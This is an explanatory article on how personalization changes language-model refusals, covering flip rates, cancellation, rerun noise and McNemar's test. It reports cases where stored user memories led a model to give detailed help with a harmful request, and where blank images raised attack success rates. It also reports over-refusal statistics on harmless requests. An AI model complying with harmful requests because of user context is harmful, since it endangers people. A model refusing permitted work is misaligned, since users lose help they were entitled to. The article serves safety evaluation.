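# Individual refusal changes and average refusal rates when language models are personalized

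## What are refusal rates, personalization and refusal flips?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, refuse some requests. Developers train them to do this, mostly to keep them from helping with crime, violence or self-harm. Evaluators measure this behavior by sending a model a fixed set of test requests and counting the refusals. The usual test gives the model no information about the user. But many chatbots now keep notes on their users, and these notes can change how the model responds to a request.

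*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) gives an example. A model with no information about the user refused a harmful request from AdvBench, a standard collection of such requests. When the model also had stored memories from the user's earlier conversations, which mentioned hiking, it treated the same request as a question about campfires and gave detailed instructions. The memories were harmless in themselves, and nobody had tampered with them. Across AdvBench as a whole, the share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 1.4% to 5.8% for one simulated user.

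### What counts as a refusal

A refusal is a response that withholds the help the user asked for, and the refusal rate is the share of requests in a test set that a model refuses. Deciding which responses count as refusals is difficult.

The simplest way to detect refusals is to search for stock phrases. The list reprinted in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if it contains "I'm sorry", "I cannot", "never" or "is not", but the last two also appear in many helpful answers. Phrase lists also miss refusals that use none of the phrases. This problem arose in the experiments in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), in which users introduced themselves before making a request. ChatGPT used more stock refusal phrases with users who gave no introduction, but it didn't refuse them more often overall. With users who introduced themselves, it tended to gently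 change the subject instead. Counting phrases would therefore have wrongly suggested that ChatGPT refused less often after an introduction.

A better way to define refusal is by what the user receives. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if it withholds usable harmful help, either with an explicit "no" or by effectively redirecting the user to something safe. A response that opens with a warning and then gives the help counts as compliance. Applying this definition requires a human or automatic judge to read the whole response.

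Partial refusals are hard to classify under any definition of refusal, and counting them can change how models compare. *UpSafe°C* (2025), which proposes a safety training method, reports partial and full refusals separately on a set of hard but harmless requests. The model trained with the new method fully refused 30.1% of them, compared with 39.9% for the same model after ordinary fine-tuning. When partial refusals are included, the rates are 39.8% and 40.9%, so the gap shrinks from about ten points to about one.

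Another common measure for harmful requests is the attack success rate, the share of these requests that receive a response judged harmful. The name comes from red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but the "attack" may be just a plain request. The automatic judge that Guo and colleagues used marks a response as harmful if it accepts the premise of the request, follows the instruction and gives details that someone could act on. Other researchers use different criteria. Among the 76 red-teaming studies surveyed in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, some borrow earlier definitions of harm, while others rely on graded ratings or safety classifiers.

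A model can fail to refuse a harmful request without giving a harmful response, so the attack success rate can be much lower than the share of requests the model didn't refuse. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to several OpenAI models, three times each. GPT-5.2 refused 98.7% of the time and gave a harmful response 1.3% of the time, which adds up to 100%. GPT-6-Luna refused 46.0% of the time and gave a harmful response 2.7% of the time, so about half of its responses fell into neither group. Some of these may have been incomplete or technically useless answers. Others may have been refusals that went undetected, since a phrase counter measured refusals and model judges rated harm. A drop in refusals of harmful requests is therefore a reason to look at the responses, but it doesn't by itself show how many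 of them could do damage.

### Harmful, borderline and harmless requests

A refusal rate also means little unless we know what kind of requests the model refused. Developers want models to refuse harmful requests, but refusing a harmless one is an error called over-refusal. It typically happens because the wording looks dangerous. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a computer program. XSTest, a widely used set of 250 safe requests, and the far larger OR-Bench both test for over-refusal.

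In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless requests near the boundary, with a rank correlation of 0.84. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of the harmless requests. A single refusal rate over a mixed set of requests would count appropriate and mistaken refusals together.

Borderline requests lie in between, and whether to answer them depends on details such as who is asking, for what purpose, and how specific the answer would be. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle them, using 47 sets of three requests about computational protein design. The requests in each set differ only in their target: an ordinary human protein, then one from a dangerous pathogen, then a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. The 19 models tested refused between 0.1% and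 94.6% of these requests. Grok 4.20 did the best job of refusing the riskiest versions while answering the ordinary ones, though it had only the seventh-highest refusal rate.

### How information about the user reaches the model

A chatbot's model responds to text made up of the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the latest request. Personalization mostly means adding information about the user to this text, which can be done in several ways.

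Researchers often use a short biography because it is easy to control. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), the prompt contains a few lines about the user, with or without a disclosure of a mental health condition, so any difference in results between the two versions is due to the disclosure. A user can also reveal information without stating it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compares explicit profiles with identities that a reader could only infer from the user's dialect.

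Commercial chatbots have more elaborate channels. Users can write custom instructions about what the model should know and how it should respond. Memories build up from conversations, and the software retrieves those that seem relevant to the request. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says the sources for personalization can include past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. A stored profile describes the user's traits or circumstances more generally than a memory does, and the model may see it whatever the topic.

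A sample prompt in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) first tells the model that it is a personal assistant, then gives custom instructions about using memories where they are relevant, and ends with the 20 memories most similar to the request. An "aggressive" variant tells the model to look for ways to connect every request to the user, so two systems with identical memories could use them quite differently. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) notes that deployed systems often insert memories as a flat list of facts and preferences, without marking which part of the user's life each fact belongs to.

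The channel also limits what the model can learn about the user. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that memory is on by default for individual users of Claude, but that Claude does not store sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics unless the user opts in. A test biography that discloses a mental health condition is therefore more like something the user has just typed, or has opted to let Claude store, than like Claude's default memory.

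### A description of the user, or a role for the model

Researchers use the word "persona" for two different things. The survey *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024) explains that the persona belongs to the model in role-playing and to the user in personalization. For example, "The user is a schoolteacher" describes the person who will receive the answer, while "Take the role of an elementary-school tutor", an example from *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025), tells the model whom to imitate.

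Assigned roles can greatly change how often a model refuses. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024), Gemma-7b refused 28.73% of the time in the role of a "black person" and 3.00% in the role of an "african-american person", although the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing. This is good evidence that refusals can depend on small differences in wording. It is weaker evidence about how the model responds to Black users, because the model was told to speak as a Black person and may sometimes have been refusing the role itself.

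### Running the same requests twice

To measure how information about the user affects refusals, evaluators run a paired comparison. They send the same requests to the same model twice, first without any information about the user (the baseline condition) and then with it (the personalized condition). Everything else should stay fixed. Guo and colleagues kept even the surrounding prompt template in their baseline and removed only the user-specific content. Otherwise, an instruction to be friendly and personal might have changed the refusals on its own.

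ChatGPT users can approximate a baseline condition by opening a temporary chat and choosing "Unpersonalized", which leaves out existing memories and custom instructions. OpenAI says ChatGPT may still use limited safety-relevant context in rare, high-risk situations.

Each request then has one of four outcomes.

| | Answered in the personalized condition | Refused in the personalized condition |
|---|---|---|
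| **Refused in the baseline condition** | Newly answered (a flip) | No change |
| **Answered in the baseline condition** | No change | Newly refused (a flip) |

A flip is a request that the model refuses in one condition and answers in the other. The request from the hiking example is newly answered. If the model had answered the stranger and refused the hiker, the request would be newly refused. The flip rate is the share of all requests that flip in either direction.

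Whether a flip in either direction is good or bad depends on the request. A newly answered request is a safety failure if the request is harmful and an improvement if it is harmless. For borderline requests, it may depend on what the model has learned about the user. Flips can also happen without personalization, because models generate text partly at random and may answer a request on one run and refuse it on another.

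### Where the counting of flips came from

The measure comes from work on model compression, which reduces the memory or computation a model needs. One compression technique, quantization, stores the model's internal numbers at lower precision. Developers used to compare a compressed model's accuracy on standard tests with the original's, and if the scores were close, they considered the models interchangeable.

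In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) also compared individual answers. They defined flips as answers that change from correct to incorrect or from incorrect to correct, and reported them as a percentage of all questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, compressing the largest Llama 2 chat model to 4 bits lowered its accuracy by 0.78 points, while 5.65% of its answers flipped. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, compression left the smallest Llama 2 chat model's accuracy unchanged to two decimal places, but 6.09% of its answers flipped.

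Answers tended to flip when the original model had given its top two options nearly equal probability, so that a small disturbance was enough to swap them. Dutta and colleagues credit earlier researchers who also distrusted aggregate accuracy and had found compressed image classifiers to be more biased at the same accuracy. They describe flips as only a warning, which may or may not show up as worse performance in use. The warning is easy to interpret for compression because a compressed model is supposed to copy the original. But a personalized model is supposed to treat people differently, so researchers need to examine the request before calling a flip an error.

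Researchers have since applied the measure to refusals, still mostly in work on compression. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites Razan and Shivam's finding that compression breaks the refusals that were weakest in the original model, which is similar to the finding about near-ties. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), the main safety measure is the share of previously refused requests that the compressed model answers. This excludes requests that the original model never refused, which would only dilute the figure.

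Averages over several models can mislead in the same way as averages over requests. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), the over-refusal rate for all models together went from 18.6% to 19.1% under 4-bit compression, while one model's rate rose by 22.4 points and another's fell by 15.2. This is cancellation, where changes in opposite directions offset each other and leave the average almost unchanged. The other way an average can hide a change is dilution, where so few requests are newly answered, compared with the number that stay the same, that the rate barely moves.

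## How can the average stay the same while many answers change?

A model can refuse different requests in two runs of the same test set and still have the same refusal rate. Suppose an evaluator sends a model the same 1,000 requests in the baseline and personalized conditions, with these hypothetical results.

| Invented example | Answered in the personalized condition | Refused in the personalized condition | Total |
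|---|---|---|---|
| **Refused in the baseline condition** | 60 (newly answered) | 640 | 700 |
| **Answered in the baseline condition** | 240 | 60 (newly refused) | 300 |
| **Total** | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The model refused 700 of the 1,000 requests in each condition, a refusal rate of 70%. But the outcome changed between the two for 120 requests, or 12%.

The average refusal rate is 70% whether personalization improved the model or made it worse. If the 60 newly answered requests were all harmful and the 60 newly refused ones all harmless, the model became less safe and less useful. If it was the other way round, the model became safer and more useful.

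*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* measures the effect of compressing the stored values that a model uses to keep track of the text so far. At the most extreme compression, Yi-1.5-9B refused 85.2% of the safe requests in XSTest, up from 2.0%. It also answered 54.9% of the unsafe requests that it had previously refused. These two failures would have partly cancelled out in a single refusal rate over the safe and unsafe requests together.

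### Net change and flip rate

The net change is the refusal rate in the personalized condition minus the rate in the baseline condition. Requests that the model refused both times count equally toward both rates, so they drop out of the subtraction. Only the flips remain:

- net change = (newly refused − newly answered) ÷ all requests
- flip rate = (newly refused + newly answered) ÷ all requests

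In the invented example, the net change is (60 − 60) ÷ 1,000 = 0, and the flip rate is (60 + 60) ÷ 1,000 = 12%.

Readers need both the flip rate and the net change in the refusal rate to calculate what share of requests were newly refused and what share were newly answered. The newly refused share is half the sum of the flip rate and the net change, and the newly answered share is half the flip rate minus half the net change. For instance, if the flip rate is 12% and the net change is +2 percentage points, 7% of requests were newly refused and 5% were newly answered.

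Refusals and answers can change at different rates even when the same number flip in each direction. In the invented example, 60 of the 700 requests refused in the baseline condition flipped (8.6%), as did 60 of the 300 answered (20%). The refusal rate stayed at 70% because the higher flip rate among answered requests exactly offset that group's smaller size. A published flip figure is also hard to interpret without its denominator, since the 60 newly answered requests are 6% of all requests but 8.6% of the baseline refusals.

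### What two refusal rates leave open

If an evaluator publishes only the baseline refusal rate r₀ and the personalized refusal rate r₁, a reader can't calculate the flip rate but can put limits on it. Here r₀ and r₁ are fractions between 0 and 1.

The flip rate is lowest when every flip goes in the same direction. It then equals the size of the net change, |r₀ − r₁|.

The upper limit on the flip rate depends on x, the share of requests that are newly answered. The model refused all of these requests in the baseline condition and answered them all in the personalized condition, so x can't exceed r₀ or 1 − r₁. The net change in the refusal rate, r₁ − r₀, equals the newly refused share minus x, so the newly refused share is x + r₁ − r₀. Adding the two shares gives a flip rate of 2x + r₁ − r₀. With x at its maximum, the flip rate is r₀ + r₁ or 2 − r₀ − r₁, whichever is smaller.

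So the flip rate can be anywhere from |r₀ − r₁| to the smaller of r₀ + r₁ and 2 − r₀ − r₁. When both refusal rates are 70%, it can be anywhere from 0 to 60%. The three rows of this table are invented examples, each with a refusal rate of 70% in both conditions.

| Invented results for 1,000 requests | Refused both times | Newly answered | Newly refused | Answered both times | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
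| Fewest possible flips | 700 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0% |
| The example above | 640 | 60 | 60 | 240 | 12% |
| Most possible flips | 400 | 300 | 300 | 0 | 60% |

The possible flip rates are much more limited when the refusal rates are close to 0 or 100%. If a model refuses 98% of requests in both conditions, its flip rate can be at most 4%, because at most 2% of requests can switch in each direction. At 50% in both conditions, any flip rate is possible. Equal refusal rates are therefore much more informative about individual changes for blatantly harmful requests, which a model nearly always refuses, than for borderline ones.

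Statisticians call these limits Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) uses them to work out how many people a change might have hurt when the average result looks fine. In one example, half of the users shown a website's old version click on something, and so do half of those shown the new version. The new version may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped everyone who would have clicked and led everyone else to click. Kallus concludes that a change with zero average effect "cannot in earnest be called" harmless.

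The flip rate is usually unlikely to reach its upper limit. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) shows that bounds of this kind are reached only in extreme cases. For the flip rate to be 60% in the invented example, the model would have to refuse every request it had answered before. If its decisions in the two conditions were independent, the flip rate would be 42% (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). Real flip rates should normally be well below the rate for independent decisions, because the content of a request affects the decision both times.

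Measuring refusal rates separately for different kinds of request narrows the range of possible flips, as Kallus also points out. Suppose the model refuses 600 of the 1,000 invented requests every time in both conditions, and refuses the other 400 25% of the time in both. The overall rate is still 70%, but only those 400 requests can have flipped, and at most half of them, so the upper limit falls from 60% to 20% of all requests.

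Kallus needs bounds because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a change. Evaluators of language models can send the same request in both conditions and count the flips, so they need bounds only if someone has discarded or withheld the individual results.

### Cancellation in real refusals

*The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that accept images as well as text refuse more often when the user attaches a meaningless picture, such as a blank white rectangle. The study counted flips in both directions. This isn't personalization, since a blank picture contains no information about the user. But the study used the same paired comparison, with the text of each request held fixed, and found clear cases of both cancellation and dilution.

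The cleanest case of cancellation came from a control experiment. An image makes the model's input longer, so the researchers had to check whether length alone could explain any effect. They took 100 harmless requests on sensitive topics from OR-Bench and padded each one with a neutral sentence, repeated up to 110 times. The filler isn't personalization either. Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model, refused 54% of the requests without padding and 54% with the longest padding. Eight requests had gone from answered to refused, though, and eight had gone from refused to answered. (A blank image that took up about as much of the input raised the rate to 86%, so length wasn't the explanation.)

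In another control, an even smaller change to the input came with more flips. Gemini 2.5 Flash received an instruction saying that any attached file was only a placeholder, though no file was attached. Replacing the word "file" with "image" moved the refusal rate from 40% to 39%, while 25 of the 100 requests flipped.

These are some of the results Zhang and colleagues reported for harmless borderline requests. The net changes and flip rates are calculated from the counts.

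| Change to the input | Model | Requests | Answered to refused | Refused to answered | Net change | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest filler text | Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 8 | 8 | 0 points | 16% |
| Blank image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100 | 7 | 7 | 0 points | 14% |
| "File" replaced by "image" | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 12 | 13 | −1 point | 25% |
| Blank image | Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 32 | 0 | +32 points | 32% |
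| Blank image | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 300 | 158 | 1 | +52.3 points | 53% |

In the last two rows, nearly all the flips go the same way, so the change in the refusal rate is almost as large as the flip rate, and the averages show nearly all of the change. In the first three rows, the averages don't show that any answers changed.

The filler text or the change of word may not have caused all of these flips. The models in this study that ran on their developers' servers could give different responses to identical inputs, even at settings meant to prevent it, so some requests might have flipped on a simple rerun. The standard significance test for paired results can't show how many of the changes were real, because it only compares the two flip counts with each other. Eight flips in each direction give no evidence that the model became more or less inclined to refuse overall, but this result is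 compatible both with no real changes and with many real changes in opposite directions.

### Dilution in real refusals

An average can also hide flips that all go in one direction, as the blank image shows. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 2% of 100 neutral requests both with and without the image, but adding the image raised its refusal rate on 100 harmless borderline requests from 12% to 63%. GPT-4o mini also stayed at 2% on the neutral requests and rose from 12% to 46% on the borderline ones. A test using only everyday requests would have found no effect in either model.

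A change in the refusal rate for one group of requests moves the overall rate by the size of that change times the group's share of the test set. If 2% of the requests in a test were like the borderline ones and the rest were like the neutral ones, Claude's 51-point rise would have moved the overall refusal rate by about one point.

Counting flips doesn't solve the problem of dilution. The flip rate in such a test would also be only about one point higher, because it has the same large denominator. Counting is enough to detect cancellation, which involves many flips, but dilution involves few, so the evaluator has to look separately at the kind of request where they occur.

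That requires knowing which kind to look at, and Zhang and colleagues at first sampled too narrowly. Their first 100 borderline requests came from the top of a file sorted by category, so all of them concerned deception or harassment. They then repeated the test with 30 requests from each of ten categories, which gave the 300 requests in the table. Claude's average rise was almost the same, 52.3 points compared with 51 in the first test. But the rise ranged from 20 points for requests about unethical conduct to 80 points for requests about deception, so even the average over borderline requests hid large differences between categories.

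An unchanged refusal rate on harmless requests also doesn't show whether a model's responses to harmful ones have changed. Attaching a blank image slightly reduced over-refusal in the open model Pixtral-12B, from 4% to 2% of harmless borderline requests, but raised the attack success rate on a set of harmful requests from 48% to 81%.

### Flips in 1,707 pairs of results

A few striking cases don't show how common cancellation is. The largest collection of evidence covers compressed models and measures correct and incorrect answers instead of refusals. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gathered 1,707 paired results from public records, each comparing a compressed model with its original on the same questions from one benchmark task. The models have between 1.3 billion and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

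In the median pair, 12.0% of the questions changed between correct and incorrect. The median difference in accuracy was 2.2 points, so the share of questions that changed was about five times the net difference. Singh also calculated this ratio for each pair, and the median was lower, at 3.85. It excludes 145 pairs in which the two models had the same accuracy, because the ratio would require dividing by zero.

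In 128 of those 145 pairs, the compressed model and the original still differed on which questions they got right. Across all 145, the median share of questions whose results changed was 7.2%. In the most extreme pair, tested on 198 geography questions, 34 answers went from correct to incorrect and 34 from incorrect to correct. More than a third of the results changed, but accuracy stayed at 42.9%. Singh warns against treating this pair as typical. Equal counts are more likely to occur by chance on a short test, and the pair comes from the older and noisier part of the collection.

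The older part consists mostly of versions that volunteers compressed from models released in 2023, and the newer part of versions from a single company. The newer versions changed far fewer answers, with a median of 4.8% compared with 13.7% for the older ones. But the net differences in accuracy shrank by almost the same factor, so the share of answers that changed was still about 5.2 times the net change in accuracy.

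The collection includes only compressed models that people chose to publish, so it isn't a representative sample. We also can't assume that the ratio of five applies to refusals under personalization. But the collection does show that cancellation is common, since it appears across hundreds of comparisons that nobody had selected for showing it.

### Why similar systems cancel most

Cancellation is easiest to understand with a simplified picture of refusal, in which each request gets a score for how strongly the model is inclined to refuse it, and the model refuses everything above a threshold. Adding something to the input can move all the scores in the same direction, which makes the model more or less cautious in general. It can also raise some scores and lower others, because the addition bears on each request differently.

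If every request's refusal score rises by the same small amount, requests just below the threshold become refusals, and no refusal becomes an answer. When the shifts differ between requests, answers can become refusals and refusals can become answers. The net change in the refusal rate mainly reflects the shared shift, while the flip rate, which is the share of requests whose outcome changes, reflects both kinds of shift. When two systems are about equally cautious overall, there is hardly any shared shift, and most of the remaining flips cancel out in the average.

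Flips in the two directions can nearly cancel by chance. If a fair coin toss decided the direction of each of the 120 flips in the invented example, the two counts would typically differ by about 11 (the square root of 120). Out of 1,000 requests, that would change the average refusal rate by about one percentage point.

Singh tested a similar idea by comparing compressed models with each other. Two versions of a model, one compressed with GPTQ and the other with AWQ, should be more alike than either is to the original. Across eight such comparisons, the median ratio of changed answers to net difference was 12.7, compared with 3.85 in the public records. In the most extreme of the eight, the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B were 0.58 points apart on 1,000 school mathematics problems, but 9.1% of the problems went from correct to incorrect between one version and the other, and 8.5% went the opposite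 way. The higher ratio fits the explanation, but Singh cautions that comparing two situations does not prove that the ratio rises steadily with similarity.

Dutta and colleagues found that compressing a model spoils about as many multiple-choice answers as it repairs, because wrong answers change much more often than correct ones. They have to change more often for the numbers to balance, since some wrong answers change to other wrong answers. When the largest Llama 2 chat model was compressed to 4 bits with one common method, 5.0% of its correct answers on MMLU changed, compared with 13.2% of its incorrect ones. Its correct answers had typically led the alternatives by a wider margin, which made them harder to flip. Changes to and from refusal may balance in a similar way. In the invented example, answers were more than twice as likely to flip as refusals, which could happen if the model's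 choices to answer had been closer than its choices to refuse.

Some direct evidence suggests that flips in safety tests come from close decisions. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* tests lightly compressed copies that predict ordinary text almost exactly as the originals do. The copies differed from the originals on several percent of harmful requests, but the overall rates moved by only about a percentage point. The paper attributes this to many replies being close to the boundary between complying and refusing, where a different early word could tip them either way.

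A personalized chatbot and its baseline are even more alike, since they are the same model with different text in front of the request. Changes toward and away from refusal could therefore plausibly cancel out, but they don't have to. Claude with a blank image was also the same model with a trivial addition, yet 158 of its 159 flips went toward refusal. The average is more likely to shift when the addition pushes many requests in the same direction. A note that the user likes hiking might change how a model reads a handful of requests without making it more cautious in general, while a note that the user is twelve years old might well make it more cautious about hundreds of them.

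## Which flips did personalization cause, and which would have happened anyway?

In the invented example, 120 of the 1,000 requests flipped between the baseline and personalized conditions. Some of them might also have flipped between two baseline runs, so the 12% flip rate mixes the effect of personalization with run-to-run variation.

### Why the same request gets different outcomes

A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from the likely options, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. At a temperature of 1, between 12.6% and 23.6% of requests, depending on the model, got more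 than one label across the five runs. The rate for a single pair of runs would be roughly half that, because five runs form ten pairs, of which 4 disagree if one run differs from the other four and 6 disagree if the runs split three to two.

Some of these changes are only between refusal and partial compliance. Across all 20 runs at the four temperatures, an average of 24.9% of requests changed label at least once. The figure drops to 11.4% when partial compliance counts as refusal.

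The same prompt often gets different responses even at a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. Servers process requests in batches, and the makeup of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects rounding. These small differences can swap two nearly tied tokens, after which the rest of the response can differ too. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12–58% of responses repeated exactly at this setting, and 1.0–4.3% of refusal verdicts changed between runs, though these flips almost cancelled out in the averages.

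The judge also adds some variation. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 of Larsen's requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels for 9 of those requests. In models that reason before answering, the reasoning adds variation too. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) generated five chains of reasoning for each request and five final responses from each chain. Whether the model refused varied much less among responses that shared a chain, so much of the variation arises during reasoning.

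### Refusal probability and the rerun flip rate

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) treats each run as a random trial whose failure probability depends on the model, the request and the temperature. We can treat refusals the same way, with a refusal probability p that a model refuses a given request in a given condition. If it would refuse 70% of the time over many runs, p is 0.7.

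Two runs of the same condition can disagree in two ways:

- The model refuses first and answers second, with probability p(1 − p).
- The model answers first and refuses second, with probability (1 − p)p.

Adding these gives 2p(1 − p), the rerun flip rate for that request.

| Refusal probability | Rerun flip rate |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 9.5% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 18% |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 42% |
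| 0.5 | 50% |

The rate, 2p(1 − p), peaks at p = 0.5 because it equals ½ − 2(p − ½)², and the squared term is zero at p = 0.5 and positive everywhere else.

The rerun flip rate for a test set is the average over its requests, and the overall refusal rate doesn't determine it. A model with a refusal rate of 70% would have a rerun flip rate of 42% if it refused each request 70% of the time, but zero if it always refused the same 70% of requests and always answered the rest.

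The formula assumes that runs are independent. Broadwater calls this a practical approximation, because conditions on a shared server could make nearby runs resemble each other.

### How a real change adds to the flip rate

Now suppose a request has refusal probability p₀ in the baseline condition and p₁ in the personalized condition, and the evaluator runs it once in each. It flips if the model refuses only in the baseline condition or only in the personalized one:

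expected flip rate = p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = p₀ + p₁ − 2p₀p₁

The rerun flip rates of the two conditions are 2p₀(1 − p₀) and 2p₁(1 − p₁). Their average is:

average rerun flip rate = p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁) = p₀ + p₁ − p₀² − p₁²

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves p₀² − 2p₀p₁ + p₁², which is (p₁ − p₀)². So:

**expected flip rate = average rerun flip rate + (change in refusal probability)²**

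Over a whole test set, the last term becomes the mean of the squared changes. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) derives this relation for fairness tests of medical AI, where a flip is a clinical decision that changes when the patient's described race, sex or insurance changes. The algebra holds for any outcome with two values.

Because the change is squared, small real effects hardly raise the flip rate. A shift of 10 percentage points in refusal probability adds only one point, and a shift of 5 points adds a quarter of a point. If a model always refuses a dangerous request in the baseline condition but answers it in 5% of runs when it has information about the user, the expected flip rate is 5%, while the average rerun flip rate is 4.75%. A test of realistic size couldn't distinguish that difference from noise. A flip rate at the rerun level therefore doesn't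 show that personalization had no effect.

The evaluator also has to measure the rerun flip rate in both conditions. Suppose personalization raises a request's refusal probability from 0.7 to 0.9. The rerun flip rate is 42% in the baseline condition and 18% in the personalized condition. The expected flip rate between conditions is 34%, which is the average of those two rates (30%) plus the square of the change in refusal probability (4 points). An evaluator who reran only the baseline would therefore find fewer flips than expected from noise, despite the 20-point shift.

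### How much changed in the invented example

The invented example had a flip rate of 12%. Suppose the evaluator reruns both conditions and finds an average rerun flip rate of 8% (also invented). The mean squared change is then 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04, and its square root is 0.2. So the typical shift in refusal probability was 20 percentage points per request, although the average refusal rate did not change.

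"Typical" here means the root mean square, which gives large shifts extra weight. The 1,000 requests can't all have shifted by 20 points, because the flip rate would then have been at least 20%. The shifts must have been uneven, but we can't tell how uneven from the two rates. Both of the following breakdowns fit those rates if half of the shifts are toward refusal and half are away from it.

| Invented breakdown of the 1,000 requests | Few large shifts | More moderate shifts |
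|---|---|---|
| Always refused in both conditions | 600 | 580 |
| Always answered in both conditions | 200 | 180 |
| Refused half the time in both conditions | 160 | 80 |
| Refusal probability shifted by 100 points | 40 | 0 |
| Refusal probability shifted by 50 points | 0 | 160 |
| **Expected flips** | **120** | **120** |
| **Average rerun flip rate** | **8%** | **8%** |

Personalization affected 40 requests in the first breakdown and 160 in the second. Subtracting 8% from 12% gives 4% of requests, which is right for the first breakdown but far too low for the second.

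The result of the subtraction is also subject to chance. Another pair of runs could easily have produced 110 or 130 flips instead of 120, and the rerun rate is an estimate too.

### Rerun rates in clinical decisions

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured rerun flip rates for a medical agent, a model that works through a case in steps, from triage to prescribing and documentation. They wrote sixteen fictional patient cases and ran each one ten times with nothing changed, recording six yes-or-no decisions per run, such as whether to admit the patient. Ten runs form 45 pairs, so there were 4,320 comparisons across all cases and decisions. For the main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the decision differed in 374 of them, or 8.7%.

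Across six models, the rerun flip rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The two smallest models of known size were at opposite ends of that range, so size did not predict the rate. These rates are for clinical decisions, and the rates for refusals may be quite different. They also depend on the settings. At temperature 0, three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer stopped varying, but a model on a commercial server still had a rerun flip rate of 2.3%.

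The average hid large differences between decisions. The main model's rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no criteria. All of the variation came from 21 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, while the other 75 came out the same way all ten times. Refusals can be just as uneven. Larsen sorted harmful requests by keyword and counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs agreed. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the requests for copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A test set's average rerun rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular request would have flipped anyway.

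A small pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues shows how leaving out a rerun could mislead researchers. They changed the description of the patient in four cases, with six decisions in each. When the patient was described as a Black woman on Medicaid, 6 of the 24 decisions differed from the reference condition, but 5 of the 24 also differed when the description stayed exactly the same. Without that rerun, the 6 differences could have looked like evidence of bias. The pilot was flawed because one prompt in the reference condition was worded differently from the rest, and the researchers draw no conclusion about bias from it.

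### McNemar's test

Evaluators can check for an overall shift in one direction without measuring the rerun rate. If a request has the same refusal probability p in both conditions, its chance of being newly refused, (1 − p)p, equals its chance of being newly answered, p(1 − p). Run-to-run variation alone should therefore produce about as many newly refused requests as newly answered ones, and a clear imbalance is evidence that personalization had an effect.

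McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, measures this imbalance. It ignores every request with the same outcome in both conditions and uses only the two flip counts:

(newly refused − newly answered)² ÷ (newly refused + newly answered)

If nothing changed, a result above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time. In the invented example, the result is (60 − 60)² ÷ 120 = 0. If 80 of those 120 flips had been new refusals and 40 had been new answers, the result would be 13.3, strong evidence of a shift toward refusal. The blank image made Claude Sonnet 4.6 newly refuse 158 requests and newly answer one, which gives a result of 155.

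The test has several versions, and the choice matters when there are few flips. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give a medical example with seven changes in one direction and one in the other. The formula above gives a p-value of 0.034, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, while the "exact" version gives 0.070. They advise against the exact version because it misses too many real differences, and recommend either the formula above or a compromise called the mid-p test, which gives 0.039 here.

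None of these versions can detect changes that cancel each other out. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated 2,000 tests of 300 cases each, with one run per condition and probabilities based on their main model's results. They used the exact version of McNemar's test.

| Simulated change in each case's probability | Average flip rate | Tests that detected a change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 3% |
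| Up 10 points in every case | 12.2% | 94% |
| Up 10 points in half the cases, down 10 in the other half | 11.7% | 5% |

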